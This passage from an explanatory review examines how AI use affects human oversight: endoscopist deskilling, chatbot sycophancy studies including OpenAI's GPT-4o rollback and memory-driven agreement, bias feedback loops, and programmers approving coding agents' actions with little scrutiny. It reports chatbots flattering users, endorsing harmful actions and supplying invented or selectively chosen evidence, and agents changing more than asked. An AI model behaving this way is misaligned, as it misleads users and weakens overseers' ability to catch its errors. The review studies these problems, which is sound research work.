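If a hospital measures AI's value by comparing colonoscopies done with AI to those done without it, it may not notice that its endoscopists are losing skill. AI's apparent benefit grows whenever unaided performance falls faster than assisted performance. In Heydari's example, the assisted score falls from 90 to 85 and the unaided score from 80 to 70, so the apparent benefit rises from 10 points to 15.

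A stricter comparison, between the team and whichever of the human or the AI scores higher alone, also hides the decline. If the AI alone always scores 75, the team starts at 90, 10 points above the human's 80, and ends at 85, 10 points above the AI's 75. Complementarity appears unchanged, although the team's score has fallen by five points and the AI alone now outscores the human alone.

The Polish study may be a real case of AI appearing to raise detection even though the rate was lower than before AI arrived. In the months after AI was installed, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't. A manager who looked only at those months would conclude that AI added 2.9 points. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved before, although that difference was not statistically significant.

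The right comparison depends on why the unaided rate fell. If using AI made doctors less attentive, the earlier 28.4% is the fair baseline and the 2.9-point benefit is not real. If the winter's patients had fewer adenomas, the fair comparison is between the two rates from those months, and AI did help. The low rate with AI is some evidence for the second explanation, since a change in patients or workload would lower both rates. But that rate would also be low if doctors had stopped searching for themselves and the AI only partly made up for it.

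Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may have inflated the results of randomised trials in which doctors who regularly used AI also treated the comparison group without it. But this would explain only part of the gains in two trials that Sánchez describes, where AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If the comparison groups had scored six points too low, as the Polish figures would suggest, this would account for less than half of the first gain and about two-thirds of the second.

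Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately track performance with and without AI. The hospital in Heydari's example would then see both scores falling.

### What lost skill does to correction

A doctor who has lost skill does worse when the AI is off, and may also be less able to correct it when it is on. The endoscopist has to notice polyps the AI misses and recognise when it has marked a harmless fold. Both require telling a polyp from normal lining without the AI's help, so a doctor who has lost that ability has little basis for overruling it.

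This loss can be hard to see in the team's results. If 100 polyps appear on screen and the aid marks 90, a skilled endoscopist might accept those and notice seven of the other ten, so the team finds 97. After losing some skill, the same endoscopist might notice only four, and the team would find 94. The total would fall by only 3%, but the endoscopist would catch 43% fewer of the polyps the aid missed. A better aid makes the effect on the total smaller and the loss of skill easier to overlook.

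Average skill is also an incomplete guide to how well someone can correct an AI. Heydari constructs an example in which two people both get 68% of cases right unaided, but one is better at the cases the AI gets wrong. That person is the more useful partner, but a test of overall accuracy would not reveal it. Someone who does less of a task may also become worse at doing it and better at supervising it.

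No colonoscopy study described here has tested whether doctors who lose skill through using AI then correct fewer of its mistakes. Budzyń and Pedersen and their colleagues measured how often doctors found growths without AI, but not what those doctors did when the AI was wrong. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. This fits the idea that skill protects against AI errors, but the inexperienced radiologists had never acquired the skill, which may differ from losing it. The groups may also have differed in confidence.

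To test the link directly, researchers could measure people's unaided skill, randomly assign some of them to work with AI for several months, and then measure it again. They would also plant errors in the AI's output before and after those months, and check whether the people who lost the most skill corrected the fewest errors. Heydari points out that people may miss planted errors because they have stopped trying, though they could still find them. Some tests should therefore give participants a strong reason to check. Those who then catch the errors need their motivation restored, and those who still miss them need practice or retraining.

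The letters about the Polish study recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators in 1983. Practice may help, but the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. If AI did cause their decline, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

The practice should also include the growths that the AI handles worst. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend specific training in serrated polyps, which are often flat and hard to see and can also lead to cancer. Budzyń and colleagues left one common type, the sessile serrated lesion, out of their detection rate to match the measure used in earlier research. They accept that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort.

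## Chatbots and users who confirm each other's views

A chatbot's reply can lean towards what the user believes, because the user's message often reveals it, whereas a polyp detector draws the same box whatever the endoscopist thinks. Chatbot sycophancy, which includes flattery as well as agreement, removes disagreements that would have warned the user of a mistake.

In the 100-case example, the person and the AI disagree on 29 questions. Suppose the person now answers first, and the AI endorses that answer in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. Disagreements fall to about 15, cases where both are wrong rise from 3 to about 12, and the best score the team could reach falls from 97 to about 88. The AI's own accuracy drops by only two or three points, so an accuracy test might not show much. The two agree more often, but the answers they agree on are now wrong about 13%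 of the time, up from 4%.

### From ratings to agreement

Developers usually train chatbots on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this can reward agreement.

1. People compare two answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. If the message contains a mistaken belief, one answer may go along with it while the other corrects it.
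2. The model that learns to predict these choices, called the reward model, gives each answer a score. In the usual version, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer to the second.
3. In the idealised case, training makes an answer's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(*β* × score), where *β* measures how hard the training pushes.

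Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 60% of the time. Its score is then higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. Suppose also that the chatbot agreed with the mistake in 30% of its answers before this training, and that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another.

| Training pressure (*β*) | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
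| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 76% |

A mild preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the chatbot. The same process can reduce sycophancy. If raters preferred the correction 60% of the time, a pressure of 5 would cut agreement from 30% to about 5%.

The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction, because the reward depends on average log odds. If raters favoured agreement by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but favoured correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the reward would still be higher for correction.

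Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreement or correction higher, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first one. For each question, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30–40%. When the researchers generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

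Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes play a part, this preference should be strongest when the user also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollout finished on 25 April, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to the answers they receive. OpenAI believes the combination of this and other changes weakened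 the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. Users' approval is a poor test for sycophancy because a sycophantic model pleases them too much.

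### What history and memory add

A chatbot that can draw on past conversations has more clues about what its user wants to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions for about two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Other readers had judged the person who wrote each post to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

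Each of the five models answered with no history, with a student's real conversations, and with a short profile summarising those conversations. Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 30% of replies, Claude Sonnet 4 in 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini in 73%. The profiles were associated with increases of 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, respectively, and the full conversations with much smaller increases of 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT-5.1, the newest model, showed no significant change with either.

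Knowledge of the user may not fully explain why the models became more agreeable. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suggest that this instruction may matter more than the history. Two models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, Llama 4 Scout by 15 points and Gemini by 9.

Models can also echo a user's opinions without praising the user. The students rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. The match improved by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had enough information to guess those views correctly. The closer match is sycophancy rather than useful personalisation if the explanation left out something the user needed to know.

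*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and found that they may also increase sycophancy. The most recent measurements, in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), cover personal agents that write their own notes and read them in later chats. In one example, a user insists that throwing away belongings is never right and asks for a method for keeping everything. The agent records that the user prefers this method. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

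The researchers ran 1,600 such tasks on 16 models, each in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. A second AI judged whether the model's answers in the later chat agreed with the user's claim, used it in reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. The table shows the average failure rate across these four measures for successive models from four developers, and for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro.

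| Model | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 15% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16% | 10% |
| GLM-5.1 | 70% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3 | 24% | 22% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 37% | 76% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 35% | 36% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 82% | 65% |

The newer GPT and DeepSeek models failed far less often than their predecessors, so this kind of sycophancy is not a fixed property of chatbots. The surrounding program also affected the failure rate, with GLM-5.1 failing more than three times as often in one program as in the other.

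Across models, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. Part of this gap may arise because agents that readily accept a claim are also more likely to save it. But when the researchers firmly instructed MiniMax-M3 not to save claims, its failure rate fell to the level of runs without a saved note, which suggests the notes themselves contribute to the failures. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it. The agent can therefore present a user's passing opinion weeks later as an established fact, and the user may not recognise it as their own.

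These failure rates are approximate. A run failed on a measure if any of three answers scored at least 3 out of 5, so a one-point scoring error can turn a pass into a failure. The AI judge's scores were within one point of a human's for 88% of answers. Some of the tasks also concern personal preferences, which a good assistant should remember and sometimes apply.

### Advice about conflicts with other people

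A chatbot's view of a quarrel with a flatmate can't be checked against a correct answer the way a claim about history can. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore used other people's judgments as the standard in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They sent 11,587 messages to 11 chatbots, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and measured how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

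| Messages | People's endorsement rate | Chatbots' average endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 48% higher than people's |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions | Not reported | 47% |

The paper's main finding is that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figures of 48, 51 and 47 average about 49, so the 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. If so, chatbots endorsed about 87% of the actions in ordinary requests for advice, compared with 39% for people.

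The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers selected posts that readers had condemned. The rates for requests for advice and for harmful actions leave out replies that took no explicit side. With a typical chatbot, only about 1,430 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions took a side, so roughly one in ten of all replies endorsed the action, which is still a lot for statements about lying or forging a signature.

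Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, each participant imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed in one of four conflicts, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the reply or chatbot was sycophantic.

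| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. This may be partly because the sycophantic advice was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

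People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic advice. They rated it about 9–15% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of returning for similar advice was 13% higher in the first and third experiments. A company that trains a chatbot on such ratings would therefore reward replies that leave people more sure of themselves. Warning labels may not help much, because people who believed a reply came from an AI and not a person trusted it less but were influenced by it just as much.

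Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from disapproving replies that made people doubt themselves. For the real conflicts, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel surer. The researchers measured intentions after one conversation and did not follow people to see whether friendships suffered.

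### A small bias that grows

Sycophancy explains how a user's view can shape an AI's answers. The AI also influences the user, and one group of users influences another through the data that trains the AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this chain of influence with a task in which people saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the set looked more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad.

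Fifty people judging groups of faces answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new groups as "more sad". Fifty new people then did the task with this network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had absorbed its bias and weren't just copying it.

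The network amplified the bias because its training data were noisy. The first group's answers were right only 63% of the time. When a network can't predict people's answers from the faces, it can improve its accuracy by choosing the more common answer. In the extreme case, a network trained on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", answered "more sad" every time. A network trained on accurate answers with the same 3-point bias reproduced the bias without amplifying it.

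People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant increase in bias. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who saw the network's answers. Much of that gap came from how the answers were labelled. People changed their minds in 32% of disagreements when they saw human answers labelled as an AI's, and in 17% when they saw the network's answers labelled as a person's.

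The experiment covers one pass of the loop, from people to an AI and on to new people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new group's answers, so the results don't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off. The network gave the same answer whatever the user thought, so the experiment shows that people can absorb an AI's bias even when the AI isn't sycophantic. In a related test, people became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager after seeing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men.

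### A perfect reasoner and a sycophantic chatbot

The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of people who became convinced of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Such reports can't show whether the chatbot caused the belief, or whether a more careful thinker would have avoided it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study the second question. The user in the model reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

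The user wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In the model, the claim is true, and the user initially gives it a 50% chance of being true. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
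3. With probability *π*, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion that the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates their belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 toward either the truth or the falsehood. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, the user therefore needs 12 more reports supporting it than supporting the truth. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

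Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. The chatbot gave them evidence for whichever opinion they happened to voice first, which made them more likely to voice it again. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

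Making the chatbot truthful reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which true fact to report. When the user voices the falsehood, a sycophantic chatbot can report a supporting fact if at least one of the two facts supports it, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact 40% of the time. If a user is already nearly certain of the falsehood, true facts will on balance strengthen the mistake once more than about 42% of replies are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimated sycophancy rate of 50–70% from tests of earlier chatbots, but those tests were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the rate may not apply to ordinary conversations.

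The researchers also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out how much from its replies. False certainty was much rarer among these users, but it remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, users noticed the pattern and stopped believing the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that was truthful misled these users more often than one that invented evidence, because its bias was harder to spot.

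If users have the right model of a chatbot, probability theory implies that they can become 99% certain of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The most dramatic result, false certainty in half of all conversations, therefore depends on users who reason perfectly from the wrong assumption that the chatbot is impartial. This is a strong reason to tell people about sycophancy, although a warning doesn't remove the risk entirely, and even a small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

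The model also leaves out anything that could break the loop from outside. Its users never ask a friend, read a newspaper or act on a belief and see what happens. Real users can do all of these, though they also reason less well than the model's users.

### When agreement is a good sign

A user and a chatbot that start out disagreeing can come to agree in four ways, and only two of them are harmful.

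| Who changes | They had been wrong | They had been right |
|---|---|---|
| The user adopts the AI's view | The user learns | The user over-relies on the AI |
| The AI adopts the user's view | The user corrects the AI | The AI is sycophantic |

As with the radiologists and their lung-clot AI, the rate of agreement alone is not enough to tell which of these is happening. Glickman and Sharot found evidence of learning when they asked people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After people worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. After they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two algorithms influenced people equally, relative to how they had performed alone, but people believed the accurate one had influenced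 them more, so they were poor judges of when an AI was making their estimates worse.

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot that answered people's own arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. The effect disappeared in a follow-up when the chatbot had to persuade people without giving counter-evidence. Because this chatbot had instructions to disagree, the result doesn't show how a chatbot behaves when its user simply wants company.

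Rani and colleagues tested whether such conversations also teach people to spot false news on their own. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They judged four alone, then discussed the same four with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and finally judged new ones alone. The chatbot searched the web and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer.

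The conversations raised accuracy on the items they covered by an average of 21 points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it 81% of the time, while those who started with the right one kept it 99% of the time. Over the same weeks, the share of users' messages that expressed agreement rose to 28.5%. The paper gives the starting share as 20.9% in the results but 23.0% in a figure caption and the discussion. The first figure is probably right, because it appears with the statistical tests, and the second looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. If so, the share rose by 7.6 points rather than 5.5.

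Neither figure is good evidence of over-reliance. The researchers had already removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so agreeing with it was nearly always correct. They also counted agreement by searching for keywords such as "yes", "okay" and "I see". The chatbot often ended its messages by asking whether its explanation had helped, and a polite "yes" would count as agreement.

The tests without AI are more informative. People's accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the final session than at the start of the first, but the confidence interval (−15.3 to +1.7) includes zero. The study therefore found no sign that a month of conversations had improved people's independent judgment, and no clear sign of harm. On new items that people judged right after talking to the chatbot, accuracy fell 15.3 points between the first and final sessions. This decline was statistically significant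 and came almost entirely from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

Because people did better again at the start of each session, Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain the larger decline. Boredom with the study or harder items later on could also explain it. The study had no comparison group that judged the same items without ever using the chatbot, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

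The researchers also sorted participants by what they wrote about the chatbot, and placed 14 of the 67 in a group that was becoming dependent on it. But they use one participant's comments as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism. That participant wrote of being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories, which could be a symptom of over-reliance or the first step towards correcting it. To tell which, the researchers would have had to leave in the items the chatbot got wrong and see whether this person still objected.

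## Programmers approving the work of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by reading a project's files, editing them, running commands, looking at the results and trying again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average. Users made about 70% of decisions about what to do, but only 20% of decisions about how to do it.

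A programmer can object at two main points. During the work, the agent may ask permission to run a command or change a file, and the user approves or rejects the action. Afterwards, someone can review the finished code. Companies usually do this through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague can comment on, approve or send back before it becomes part of the project.

Reviewing an agent's code and checking its actions before approving them catch different problems. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, and a series of harmless actions can produce a program that doesn't work. People who are careful about one check are not necessarily careful about the other. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed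 most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, which is not significantly different from the 67% among the other developers.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work that follows one instruction.

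One reading is that people check less as they grow used to the agent. They may interrupt it more often, but not enough to make up for no longer looking at individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

Anthropic favours the other reading, that users direct their scrutiny better as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

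The rise in interruptions is weak evidence for this, because people who auto-approve can no longer object by rejecting an action. Suppose a new user sees five permission prompts per turn and rejects 3% of them, each independently. They would reject at least one action in 14% of turns, and would also interrupt some turns. If they then switched to auto-approval and interrupted 9% of turns, they would be objecting less often than before. With only one prompt per turn, total objections would hardly change.

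Many interruptions are not corrections. Claude itself classified 500,000 interruptions and found that users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections by interrupting in only about 3% of turns.

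A further weakness of the comparison between new and experienced users is that the most experienced were heavy users, who may have been readier to trust an agent from the start. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings steer newcomers towards approving each action.

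Most importantly, the data do not show whether the actions that went ahead were sound, or whether people interrupted when the agent was wrong. The same question remains unanswered for the radiologists who came to disagree less with their lung-clot AI. Less supervision may be reasonable if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

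The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support for each reading. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in over a risky or destructive command. Developers therefore seem to direct their attention selectively, mainly to whether the agent is doing what they wanted and less to whether it is about to cause damage. Those who gave agents more freedom did not use more safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve more actions without close review. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they show what developers believe they do.

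### 97 approvals in 100 prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and argues that manual review "can become habitual". Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

An approval rate of 97% is not enough to show that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 prompts are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The contrast with plans isn't conclusive either, since users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach but have little reason to reject a request to list the files in a folder.

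Better evidence comes from an experiment described in the same announcement. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its real text. The command never ran. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. They rejected the command 13.6% of the time. An automated check, which judges each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

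| Who caught the dangerous command | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both the person and the automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the person | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

These testers could have added almost nothing to the automated check. Together, the testers and the check would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those that it missed, although the second figure is based on only six catches.

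Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the argument about habit, although people who reached 50 prompts may already have been clicking faster than others. Habit can't be the whole explanation, since testers missed about five in six even early on. Some may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. Developers working on their own code might do better.

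Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that manual approval works badly. It built the automated check that outperformed the testers, and it made the argument while announcing that this check would replace manual approval by default for many customers. In the same announcement, it promoted longer unattended work and reported that business customers who adopted the check produce about 25% more pull requests. In February, it had already argued against rules requiring people to approve every action.

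Researchers outside the company have found signs of the same habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so programmers who approve most requests could still be careful with the few that matter most. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant requests for confirmation lead to unsafe behaviour, but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

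### Fifty-two engineers and an unfamiliar library

Reviewing code requires the ability to find errors in it, and people may not develop that ability if an AI writes the code while they are learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They built two features with Trio, and half the engineers had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. All knew that a quiz would follow.

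The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), describes the gap in scores as 17%, but it is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group's average score was about a quarter lower.

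The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors. Engineers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them on their own, which may have taught them how the library fails.

Weak debugging skills matter for review because an agent's faulty code often looks correct. The program runs, the explanation sounds reasonable, and the tests may pass because the agent wrote them with the same misunderstanding that caused the fault. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. A reviewer who can't find such faults must rely mostly on the agent's own account of its work, so the reviewer's approval adds little evidence that the code is correct.

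The engineers in the trial failed to gain a new skill rather than losing an old one, so the trial does not show deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) nevertheless presents it, alongside the Polish colonoscopy study, as evidence of deskilling. In the same article, the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes the result more precisely, as people borrowing skills from the AI without developing their own.

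How people used the assistant may also matter. Twelve participants relied on it to write or debug their code, and their groups averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it for explanations or asked about concepts, and their groups averaged 65% or more. These habits weren't randomly assigned, so the second twelve may have been more eager to learn. The quiz came right after the task, so it doesn't show whether the difference would last.

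The assistant in this trial answered questions in a sidebar, and Anthropic expects agents to have a larger effect. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits code directly. The study randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either this agent or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent's users met more of the requirements but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, they did about equally well, although the agent's users had better code to build on.

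Reviewing the agent's edits more carefully may not fix this. Students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those whose edits were applied automatically. But only seven students used the first method and six the second, and the first group had also scored higher on a test before the task. That group still understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

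Other evidence suggests that a background in coding matters less than it used to. In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people in software jobs reached "verified success" in 34% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. However, Anthropic counted passing tests, saved work and the user's explicit approval as verification. A user who can't find the errors in a program would still approve it, so this measure can't show whether weaker programmers let more mistakes through.

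### Twice as many changes and a steady share of reverts

Even a skilled reviewer needs time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase. The paper's main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same months, is that AI use raised output by a factor of about 1.5.

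The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume.

| | Before, per 100 pull requests | Later, for the 310 that replaced them |
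|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. AI reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

Overload explains programmers' approval of agents' work better than blind trust in AI does. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to receive a human review. The labelled pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Throughout the study, the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. In a survey by Wu and colleagues,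 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents.

Studies of other projects have mixed results. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code, had no recorded review, and only 16% had visible human involvement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared AI-assisted and other pull requests in open-source AI projects. The AI-assisted ones typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for much of it. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written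 code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 practitioners said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes when they were unsure, but the study did not observe whether they did.

Thinner review at the company did not lead to a visible surge in bad code. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem) fell slightly. If there had been much more broken code, developers would probably have had to undo more of it. Developers did open more bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but the number of new features they opened rose by almost the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general.

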